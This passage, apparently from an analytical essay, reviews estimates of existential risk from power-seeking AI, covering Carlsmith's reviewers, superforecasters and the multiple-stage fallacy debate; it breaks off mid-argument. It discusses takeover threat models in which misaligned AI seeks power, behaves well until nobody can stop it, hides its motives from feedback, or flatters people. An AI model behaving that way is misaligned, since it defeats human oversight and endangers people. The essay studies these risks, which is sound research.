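Reviewers could also reach the same total for different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both answered 2 per cent. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but he expected severe consequences if people deployed misaligned ones. If Wallace had used Carlsmith's 65 per cent for feasibility, his total would have been 11 per cent. The software engineer thought APS systems were almost certainly coming and alignment would be hard, but expected early failures to teach people enough to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. With Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the premise that failures would cause that much damage, the engineer's total would have been 15 per cent.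 Someone who saw only the two totals would think the reviewers agreed and were both less worried than Carlsmith.

### Whether misaligned systems would seek power

Garfinkel gave the alignment premise a probability of 15 per cent. In his completed copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called instrumental convergence and its significance the least convincing part of the argument. He accepted that the best way to pursue the vast majority of possible objectives would involve gaining power in harmful ways. But developers do not choose objectives at random, so he doubted that this was much evidence about the systems they would build.

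He illustrated this with a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. Almost everything the car could do next requires the engine, so starting it is useful for nearly any objective. But if people give the car negative feedback whenever it starts the engine, it will soon stay still. Giving the car many more speeds to choose from makes the engine useful for more things, but it doesn't make the training any harder.

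Carlsmith argued that a planner with faulty objectives would usually seek power. Garfinkel's counterexample was a system whose trainers penalise all violence and also penalise going through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that particular door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it walks through other fire exits because its objectives are faulty, but it still harms nobody and does not seek power.

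Garfinkel thought that world conquest was very far from anything a developer would reward in a product such as a personal assistant. He argued that a system could learn it by trial and error only if its trainers kept rewarding clumsy attempts at coercion along the way. He contrasted planes, which crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, with trousers, which don't explode however they are ordinarily made. He thought it was still an open question where building a useful AI that is very unlikely to kill everyone falls between these two cases.

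Carlsmith found the examples helpful and agreed that it might be better to estimate misaligned power-seeking directly. He worried less that trainers would reward visibly bad behaviour than that they would reward good behaviour produced for bad reasons. Training a science AI, for example, might first give it the objective of learning as much science as possible. If the AI then behaved well until nobody could stop it, feedback on its behaviour would leave that objective in place. He said he would feel much better if he knew this would never happen.

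Garfinkel also asked Carlsmith to consider a couch potato, who makes plans and understands what power is but has no interest in seizing it. Carlsmith replied that the difficulty is building something equally harmless that also outperforms humans at science and military strategy, though he conceded that many excellent scientists are similarly uninterested in seizing power. By then the two agreed on quite a lot, but they still differed on whether feedback that removes bad behaviour also removes the motive for it. An estimate of 15 per cent seems reasonable if it usually does, but 40 per cent may be too low if a capable planner can easily keep the motive while hiding it.

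Thorstad gave the same premise 0.1 per cent. He wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence and a clearer account of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness a system needs. He later developed the first complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), where he argues that the case for this risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one strong enough. Even if he is right, the failure of those defences does not show that the thesis is false. To reach 0.1 per cent, a reader also has to think that power-seeking is very unlikely in the absence of a successful argument for it.

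Wallace, who answered 30 per cent, doubted that alignment is a separate problem from building the systems. He suspected that nobody will know how to make an APS system without understanding much about its goals, and he was sceptical that people would teach it those goals by anything as crude as training data. If he is right, much of the work on alignment will be done by the time anyone can build a dangerous system. His view also fits his low credence for feasibility, since it implies that crude training would not produce APS systems.

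### Whether people could recover

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's credences up to a trillion dollars of damage, except the one for feasibility, but disagreed about what would happen next. He saw human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. He wrote that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet the rest of the world contains it. He expected a misaligned AI to meet the same resistance, because people could use the many other AI systems that would exist by then to fight it. People could also attack its supply of computing power by having the US Navy intercept chip shipments or by destroying data centres with missiles.

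Carlsmith replied that rivalry between powerful agents does not necessarily help the weak, just as rivalry among humans has not helped chimpanzees. He imagined many AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that could not defeat one another but were all too strong for humans. People would be safe only if they stayed competitive, either by building equally capable aligned APS systems or by having other tools that were good enough. He regarded relying on other tools as a temporary fix at best. He also pointed out that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a misaligned system might need only a small share of the world's computers to be dangerous.

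Levinstein made two complaints similar to Aschenbrenner's. He wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to the advantages humans might have besides intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily, which military strength would not prevent. He gave disempowerment a probability of 50 per cent, and his overall estimate was more than twice Carlsmith's.

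Kokotajlo gave disempowerment 95 per cent. He thought much of the optimism in the debate depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways the world could fail to get suitable ones. He expected governments and companies to respond badly to any they did get. On this view the premises are closely linked, because if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the warnings have probably failed, and there is little reason to expect the next one to work. Kokotajlo also expected this much sooner than most reviewers did, with a median date of 2030 for APS systems.

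Some of the disagreement in the last columns comes from how reviewers divided the scenarios between premises. Aschenbrenner expected people to stop an obviously hostile AI, so he thought any AI they let take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, for example one that maximised GDP and neglected opera. He mostly counted only catastrophic cases as disempowerment, and said he would have given the catastrophe premise a lower probability if he had included milder ones. He still put that premise at only 50 per cent, partly because an AI might end up with better values than ours. Garfinkel had trouble with the premise before disempowerment. He could not tell what a trillion dollars of damage would look like, and would rather have skipped that premise and estimated permanent disempowerment directly. Comparing two people's answers to a single late premise can therefore be misleading, even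 when the products of their probabilities are comparable.

### The superforecasters

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the second exercise in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment Inc., a company that organises superforecasters. The contract covered a review of Carlsmith's premises and some separate forecasts about AGI.

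The 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first worked alone and submitted their answers in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median working alone, September 2022 | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
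|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' final medians are more pessimistic than Carlsmith's credences on the first three premises, with a product of 42 per cent against his 21, but more optimistic on the later ones. The products through the fourth premise are fairly close, at about 10 per cent for the superforecasters and 13.5 for Carlsmith, so most of the difference in the final products comes from the last two premises. Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, while the superforecasters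 gave 5 per cent. They also thought that disempowerment was more likely than not to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds, which may have contributed to the rise in the first row. But in that time the forecasters also argued with each other and new people joined, so the table doesn't show how much each change affected the estimates.

In the separate forecasts, the group gave AGI a 12 per cent chance of existing by 2043, 40 per cent by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6 per cent chance that losing control of it will cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its future potential by 2200. Multiplying 40 per cent by 6 per cent gives 2.4 per cent, more than the 1 per cent they gave for Carlsmith's argument. Both answers can be right, because the separate question allows another 130 years and does not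 require all six of his premises. Their estimate that APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070 is harder to explain. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, which makes the numbers compatible, but he left open whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he wrote that the forecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He did not know how far to trust their numbers alone on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives nobody special authority.

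He did not think he could ignore the results, though. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, then low ones had to make him less confident, but only slightly, because he had expected them. He cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another project in which superforecasters gave lower estimates than domain experts, as similar evidence. He also acknowledged that his first reason for setting aside the numbers, that he found the reviews unpersuasive, might be weak. Good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh familiar considerations, and a written review might not show that skill.

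### Products and overall estimates

Most reviewers seem to have calculated their overall probability by multiplying their probabilities for the premises. Garfinkel wrote that his answers implied 0.4 per cent, and Aschenbrenner listed where he differed from Carlsmith and gave the result. In most rows of the reviewers' table, the overall answer and the product are the same apart from rounding. We can learn little from their agreement, because the product would have been a useful check only on an overall answer reached by setting the premises aside and judging the final event directly.

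Kokotajlo is the clear exception. His credences in the six premises multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall answer was 65 per cent. The question covered only scenarios in which all six premises are true, so the two figures ought to match. He worried that splitting the event into stages had lowered his answer, and he also gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself. Small changes to each credence would close the gap, since six credences of 87 per cent multiply to about 43 per cent and six of 93 per cent multiply to about 65 per cent.

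The survey of Carlsmith's superforecasters had an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It asked whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith does not tally the replies in his summary, but the individual forecasts from September 2022 are available. More than half of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure that matches their own product, apart from rounding. One forecaster's credences multiply to 0.007 per cent, but the overall answer was 5 per cent. Another's multiply to 0.4 per cent, with an overall answer of 15 per cent. At least one gave an overall answer lower than the product, 12 per cent compared with 16, and one wrote "20% or around 0".

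The two very large upward gaps could have arisen because dividing the question into stages made the products too low, or because those forecasters included routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, despite the wording of the question.

In the group figures for May 2023, the six medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, while the median overall answer was 1 per cent. This gap doesn't by itself show the same thing, because it could have appeared even if every forecaster had multiplied perfectly. The product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose Ann gives two premises 90 and 10 per cent, Bob gives them 10 and 90, and Carol gives them 90 and 90. The median for each premise is 90 per cent, so the medians multiply to 81 per cent, but the three people's products are 9, 9 and 81 per cent, with a median of 9. If Carol changes both her answers to 10 per cent, the medians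 multiply to 1 per cent, while the median product is still 9.

Both distortions can occur in real data. When the superforecasters worked alone, their median answers to the six premises multiplied to 0.9 per cent, but the median of their individual products was about 0.14 per cent. Many of them had one or two very low credences, often on different premises, which the medians did not reflect. The same thing happened with the twelve reviewers, whose median answers to each premise multiply to about 9 per cent, nearly twice Carlsmith's figure, although their median overall answer is 2.75 per cent.

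For the superforecasters, the product of the medians was three times the median overall answer in September 2022 but only a fifth of it in May 2023. Testing whether the stages lowered anyone's estimate requires comparing each person's product with the direct judgement that person made before multiplying.

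## Whether multiplying stages pushes the answer too low

The suspicion that dividing an event into stages lowers its estimated probability is older than Carlsmith's report. In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists several stages leading to an event, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a small number. Yudkowsky thought this could make almost anything look improbable.

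### The Trump forecast

His example came from Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, lists Silver's six stages: a free-for-all among the candidates, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent.

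By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver had given him a 50 per cent chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74 per cent.

Yudkowsky thought the main mistake was failing to condition on the earlier stages. Silver should have estimated the probability for the delegate stage by assuming that Trump had already won in the early states, but he had probably pictured Trump as he stood the previous summer. Yudkowsky thought that knowing the rule does not solve the problem, because people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. He also warned that people forget about routes that skip a stage, though he did not think this had hurt Silver's forecast much. People also tend to choose probabilities near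 the middle of the scale, so each extra stage lowers the product, which gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to add stages.

People find it hard to avoid moderate probabilities because the correct numbers can sound arrogant. Yudkowsky worked out that the market price implied something like a 90 per cent chance that Trump would collect the delegates and an 80 per cent chance that the convention would then nominate him. Few people would have dared to write those figures in advance, especially if they had read about overconfidence. The more stages there are, the higher each probability has to be to reach the same answer. If the right answer is 80 per cent and the question is split into twenty stages, the stages must average about 99 per cent. Someone who never goes above 95 per cent can't get a product higher than 36 per cent.

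Silver's miss is weak evidence by itself, because events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also granted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015. The comparison with the markets is stronger evidence, but besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, the bettors knew how many states he had won, by how much, and which rivals had dropped out. A forecaster could correctly give Trump a 25 per cent chance on average across the cases in which he gets that far, and bettors could still give him 74 per cent in a case where he got there easily.

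Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a problem that does not depend on whether Trump won the nomination. Seventeen candidates were running, and each had to get through much the same stages. If each had a 2 per cent chance, the chances would add up to only 34 per cent, although one of the seventeen was almost certain to be the nominee. Trump's rivals, if anything, faced greater obstacles, because he led the polls. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam blamed the assumption that the stages are independent. Winning one stage helps a candidate win the next, and so does whatever led to the first win.

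The election analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's later admission that he had not built a real statistical model. Wang also discusses Silver's view that he should have started from 10 to 12 per cent. Six stages at 69 per cent each would have given 11 per cent. Neither 50 nor 69 per cent sounds overconfident for a single stage, yet raising every stage from 50 to 69 per cent makes the answer seven times as large.

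### Soares tests Carlsmith and himself

Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, applied the idea to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argued that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50 per cent, so an argument with n stages comes out near 1 in 2^n whatever it is about. Six stages give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, 4.4 per cent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities came mostly from this effect.

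The separate credences fit the pattern less well. Carlsmith's six have a geometric mean of 61 per cent. Three credences with the same mean would have given 23 per cent in the three-premise version in his appendix. He got 4.6 per cent, from credences with a geometric mean of 36 per cent. So he did not just choose middling numbers and accept their product, though he may have chosen the new credences to match his earlier answer.

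Soares also tested himself. He had given the premises of the three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He guessed that using six premises would give a lower result, then quickly chose numbers for them, to the nearest 5 per cent: 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100. These multiply to 69 per cent. His estimate for alignment had fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, and his combined estimate for the later steps had fallen from 95 to about 90 per cent. The two results should have matched, because he was certain of strong incentives and so the longer list ruled out nothing that the shorter one allowed.

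This is one person's off-the-cuff experiment, and he had predicted the result. It also suggests that the effect is small compared with the disagreement it was meant to explain. The extra stages divided Soares's answer by 1.1, while his answer to the three-premise version is 17 times Carlsmith's. The extra stages might lower the answer more for someone with less extreme views, since multiplying by numbers near 100 per cent barely reduces the product. Carlsmith attributed the gap to being more optimistic than Soares about many separate things, such as how easy alignment is and how competently the world responds, which added up.

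Soares thought that conditional probabilities should become extreme as the list goes on, until splitting the remaining steps could no longer lower the total. If a few surprising stages have already happened as predicted, there is probably some underlying cause that makes the later stages likely too.

### How a hidden cause lowers the product

A simple example shows how much such a cause can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires five premises to be true. Each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 30 per cent chance if it is easy. Once we know whether alignment is hard or easy, the premises are independent. Anyone who considers one premise by itself should therefore give it 60 per cent, the average of 90 and 30.

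Five premises at 60 per cent multiply to 7.8 per cent. But the true probability is the average of the probabilities in the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.3^5 = 0.296

That is 29.6 per cent, almost four times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the world where alignment is hard, because in the other world each premise has a 30 per cent chance and all five almost never come true together. Each premise that comes true is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the next premise more likely.

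| Premises already true | Probability that alignment is hard | Probability of the next premise | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| One | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| Two | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| Three | 96% | 88% | 33.2% |
| Four | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

A person can know that the later premises need higher numbers and still get an answer that is too low. If she raises each of them only half as far above 60 per cent as she should, her product is 16 per cent, little more than half the true figure. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake when they only imagine that the earlier stages have happened.

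The product comes out too low here because the premises tend to be true together. But some premises about AI may make others less likely. If a misaligned system did a trillion dollars of damage, frightened governments might act, and permanent disempowerment could become less likely than it had seemed before. Ignoring that effect would make the product too high.

The hidden cause can also be which forecaster is right. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, Garfinkel's credences multiply to 0.4 per cent and Kokotajlo's to 44 per cent. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to have the correct picture should average those totals to get 22 per cent. If she instead averages their answers to each premise and multiplies the six averages, she gets 7.7 per cent. That calculation still gives the two reviewers equal weight after five premises have come true, when she should have become more confident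 in Kokotajlo.

### The correlations among the reviewers

In *Multiple stages of fallacy*, posted on LessWrong in June 2023, the user aront looked for links between the six premises in the published reviews. For each of the fifteen pairs of premises, aront measured whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one also tended to give a high probability to the other. The calculation used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false, which spreads out figures close to 0 and 100 per cent. Thirteen of the fifteen correlations were positive. If the sign of each correlation had been decided by a coin toss, there would have been a 0.4 per cent chance of two or fewer negative ones.

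aront then warns readers to put almost no trust in this number. All fifteen correlations come from the same few people, so they are not independent. The probability of a result if the premises were unrelated is also different from the probability that they are unrelated given that result. In a footnote, aront asks whether the post would have included the analysis if it had come out the other way.

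Aront's handling of the data is another reason for doubt. Aront left out one of the anonymous reviewers. For Soares, aront used the answers to the three-premise version and divided each of the two 95 per cent figures evenly among the premises it covered. Soares, who is very pessimistic, therefore has figures of about 98 per cent on five premises, which by itself pushes the correlations up.

Even if the correlation were solid, it would show that pessimists tend to be pessimistic about everything, as one would expect if they share a general view of the world. It would not show that any reviewer had failed to condition. The correlation matters more to readers who must decide which reviewer to believe, like the one choosing between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo.

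Aront's main argument concerns such readers. People usually estimate the risk from AI because somebody else thinks it is high. If the first few premises come true against their expectations, they should start to trust the other person's judgement, even if they still can't follow the reasoning. Aront compares this to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. The trader should be more reluctant to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated.

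The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple procedure generates an endless list of statements consistent with the reasoner's axioms, the probability the reasoner assigns to the next statement, given all the earlier ones, approaches 100 per cent. The theorem describes what happens as the list grows without end, so we can infer little from it about six premises.

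### Defences of multiplying

The chain rule holds in all these examples. With the correct conditional probabilities, the five premises in the table multiply to 29.6 per cent, however finely someone splits them. The error comes from poor estimates of those probabilities, and people can improve the estimates and still multiply them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" hides the difference between using many stages and estimating them badly, because a critic can point to the stages without showing that anyone made a mistake in them.

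Carlsmith went further in his reply to Soares. He thinks that every argument has a real degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation reflects accurately. His example of a truly conjunctive claim is that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you. To assess this claim, one should estimate the probability of each part more or less independently. A single overall judgement, or a version with very few premises, can obscure how many separate things have to happen. He also pointed out that a possible bias in one way of estimating does not show that another way is better.

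When a common factor links the premises, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise too. If Trump's skill as a campaigner carries him through every stage, the forecaster should estimate how likely he is to be a very good campaigner, and then how likely he is to win with and without that skill. The calculation that gave 29.6 per cent treats the difficulty of alignment the same way. Carlsmith's third premise is already that alignment is much harder, so anyone who follows his instructions takes this into account when estimating the last three premises. Any unnoticed link between the premises would therefore have to come from something else.

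Carlsmith named some factors that could link the premises: AI capabilities might improve very suddenly, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. He saw little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is, when powerful AI arrives and how well people respond to it. But he was sympathetic to Soares's argument that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He said he had been thinking of revising his probability for permanent disempowerment to allow for a closer link with the premise before it.

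He would not reduce the argument to fewer than about three premises: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He thought reasonable people could have largely separate doubts about each. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive, but said the method works only for someone skilled at pushing conditional probabilities towards the extremes, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

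The other target of Yudkowsky's post was Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would one day live again. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) pointed to a footnote in his original post, where he had explained that each probability was conditional on nothing earlier on the list having gone wrong. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought them very unlikely. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

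Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. It is hard to imagine that A, B and C have all happened and to revise every later estimate accordingly, and this made him trust such estimates less. In his first version, the "other" categories together gave a 75 per cent chance of some unlisted failure, which he later thought far too high. A commenter showed how hard full conditioning would have been. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, in which case almost every later failure would also seem less likely.

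Kaufman still thought the method was probably good in general, and that two examples were too few to settle the question. Businesses use it to predict what share of the people who see an advertisement will click on it, look at the product and buy it, and he said this works much better than guessing the final share directly. This is limited evidence that the method works for AI risk, because a business can calculate each conditional probability by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, while someone estimating AI risk has to rely on imagination.

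### Bentham's Bulldog and the five stages

The argument resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares contend that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent. He called even this risk insane and far higher than anyone should tolerate.

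He reached the figure by listing five things that could prevent the disaster. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there is a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, there is a 70 per cent chance that better alignment methods will. If those fail too, he gave a 60 per cent chance that people catch an AI trying something terrible and shut the technology down, and after that a 20 per cent chance that AI would be unable to defeat humanity anyway. The catastrophe happens only if all five fail:

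0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because once Trump had passed the first three stages, he was very likely to pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI might still be stopped. He said people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities that an argument needs.

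Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying "this is conditional" does not make it so, and accused him of all three errors Yudkowsky describes. Harms objected most to a remark that the outside view leaves considerable uncertainty at each step. An outside view is an estimate from general experience or other people's opinions, without a detailed picture of the case. Harms argued that anyone deep inside a particular hypothetical world has to reason about that world rather than use a generic number.

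He illustrated this with a century of superintelligent AI. Someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving 2026, then 2027, and so on, and gives 99 per cent for every year. Multiplied over a hundred years, these estimates imply a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. But the estimate for a year such as 2093 ignores the evidence that 67 years of survival would provide. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction every year. The risk in the first year is still 1 per cent. But if people are still alive at the start of 2093, AI is probably harmless, and the risk for that year is about 0.4 per cent. The total risk over the century is 43 per cent. Careless multiplication makes catastrophe look too likely in Harms's example because a single fatal year is enough. The method favours whichever side needs only one stage to go its way, and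 that is not always the optimists.

The two 70 per cent figures look suspicious. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so other methods should be less likely to work too. But he may have already accounted for this by giving those methods a 90 per cent chance of success in general and lowering it to 70 for a world in which ordinary training had failed. We would need his unconditional estimates to know. If the earlier failures should have raised the chance that other methods fail, and the chance that nobody shuts the technology down, to 50 per cent each, the total would be 5.4 per cent instead of 2.6.

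Much of the dispute is about AI rather than about multiplying stages. Bentham's Bulldog takes the friendliness of existing models as evidence that training works. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that they seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He expects training on human approval to teach a capable AI to say what people want to hear. Two people who disagree about this will give ordinary training very different chances of success, whether or not they multiply that estimate by estimates for four other stages.

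### What would count as a measurement

Researchers could test whether extra stages lower people's answers by giving the same question to two randomly chosen groups, one with three premises and the other with six, and comparing the products. Soares made this comparison using only his own answers. A lower product from the longer list would show that the number of stages matters, but the shorter list might be the less accurate one. To find out, researchers would need to test both lists on a large set of events whose outcomes they can check.

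Psychologists have measured something close to the habit of giving middling answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each possibility the question presents. If people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they see two possibilities, and their answers lean towards one half. If they are asked which day will be hottest, they see seven, and their probability for Sunday leans towards one seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, supported this effect but found that it depends on context more than expected.

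A premise that is either true or false suggests two possibilities, so this research gives some support to Soares's 1 in 2^n. But a pull towards 50 per cent raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones. If the six premises deserve 80 per cent each and people say 70, the product falls from 26 per cent to 12. If they deserve 30 per cent each and people say 40, it rises from 0.07 per cent to 0.4. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every premise gets 1.6 per cent, whether the true risk is higher or lower. So the effect supports the claim that 5 per cent is an underestimate only if there is some other reason to think that the premises deserve high probabilities.

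Direct judgements of combined probabilities are also biased. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a combination of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance of several things all happening and underestimated the chance of at least one happening. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who were given more experience with the separate events made estimates that tracked the true probabilities of the combinations more closely but were still too high.

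This makes it harder to interpret a gap like Kokotajlo's, between a product of 44 per cent and an overall answer of 65 per cent. Multiplying stages may have made the product too low, the direct judgement may have been too high for the reason Bar-Hillel found, or both.

Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed people brief visual scenes made up of shapes and asked for several probabilities, including conditional ones. The ratio that defines a conditional probability was a poor predictor of people's direct estimates of it. People are unlikely to follow the definition more closely when judging AI systems that nobody has built than when judging shapes they have just seen.

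*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two studies in which people estimated a value by breaking it into parts and multiplying them. Decomposition improved the estimates for nine problems in which the value was extreme and very uncertain, but not for six others. The probability of an AI takeover is uncertain, and some people think it is extreme. But a person estimating an unfamiliar quantity can multiply figures that have nothing to do with surprise, while a chain of premises requires a new judgement about the world at every step.

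*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) comes closer to the test that the dispute needs. It compared people's direct probabilities for an adversary's actions with probabilities calculated from answers to narrower questions. It scored both against what happened, using rules under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. It also checked whether the exercise had changed people's direct answers. The narrower questions did not form a chain of stages like Carlsmith's, but researchers could score such chains in the same way, on elections or product launches.

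Yudkowsky and Soares offered no test of this kind when they made the charge. Even aront, who was 75 per cent confident that multiplying stages makes answers too low, had seen no good evidence that it does so in practice. To test Yudkowsky's claim about imagined surprises, forecasters could estimate before a primary season how likely each candidate would be to win the nomination if they won the first three states. If a candidate then won all three, the forecasters would estimate that candidate's chances again. Other news would also affect the second estimate in any one race. But if the second estimates were higher on average over many races, the forecasters would have been underestimating how much those early victories would change their minds.

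## Whether catastrophe needs every premise to be true

Even with flawless conditional probabilities, Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent would cover only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. The whole risk is a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe with at least one premise false)

Carlsmith guessed that the second term would add a percentage point or two. People who complain that his model is conjunctive often suspect that the term would add far more.

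### Routes outside the premises

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave some extra probability to catastrophes that do not fit the premises, separately from his complaint about the number of stages. Carlsmith asked which ones he meant and suggested three: people might deploy unattractive misaligned systems by accident, they might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or alignment might be easy and people might bungle it anyway. The first two were already in Carlsmith's report. Soares mostly had accidental deployment in mind and, more generally, strange and surprising ways to violate some clause in the premises.

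Carlsmith did not think most of the risk came from cases in which one of his premises was false. A catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI more or less requires the capable planning systems in his first premise. Almost any story of such a catastrophe also includes enormous damage, the disempowerment of humanity and a terrible result, so the last three premises exclude very little. The remaining premises concern incentives and the difficulty of alignment. He thought all the main stories of doom involved both, and that the exceptions made up well under half of the risk.

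If the exceptions made up exactly half of the total, the total would be 10.2 per cent, so his reply still allows a much higher number. His credences give 13 per cent to worlds where APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, and 31.2 per cent to worlds where the incentives are strong but alignment is not much harder. To double the total, catastrophe would need a probability of about 11.5 per cent across those worlds. His later credences give it a probability of 24.7 per cent in worlds where both premises are true. A reader would therefore have to think that easy alignment or weak incentives reduce the probability of catastrophe by only about half. Someone who expects extreme carelessness might think so, but none of the three examples supports a probability as high as 11.5 per cent.

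Soares's estimate is much higher than Carlsmith's mainly because they disagree about the premises. Routes to catastrophe that the premises omit also cannot explain the gap. In the three-premise version, Soares gave survival a 23 per cent chance, and 15 of those points cover worlds where nobody can build APS systems by 2070. Unless weaker systems are dangerous too, other routes could raise his 77 per cent by only about 8 points.

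### Whether survival is the conjunction

Soares had a deeper objection, about whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every item on a list to come true. Carlsmith's positive version, in which any one thing going well is enough for safety, did not reassure him. If each stage gets a probability of about 50%, a six-stage argument of this kind puts the chance of survival at about 63 in 64, just as the original puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 64.

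He offered a different kind of positive argument. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent:

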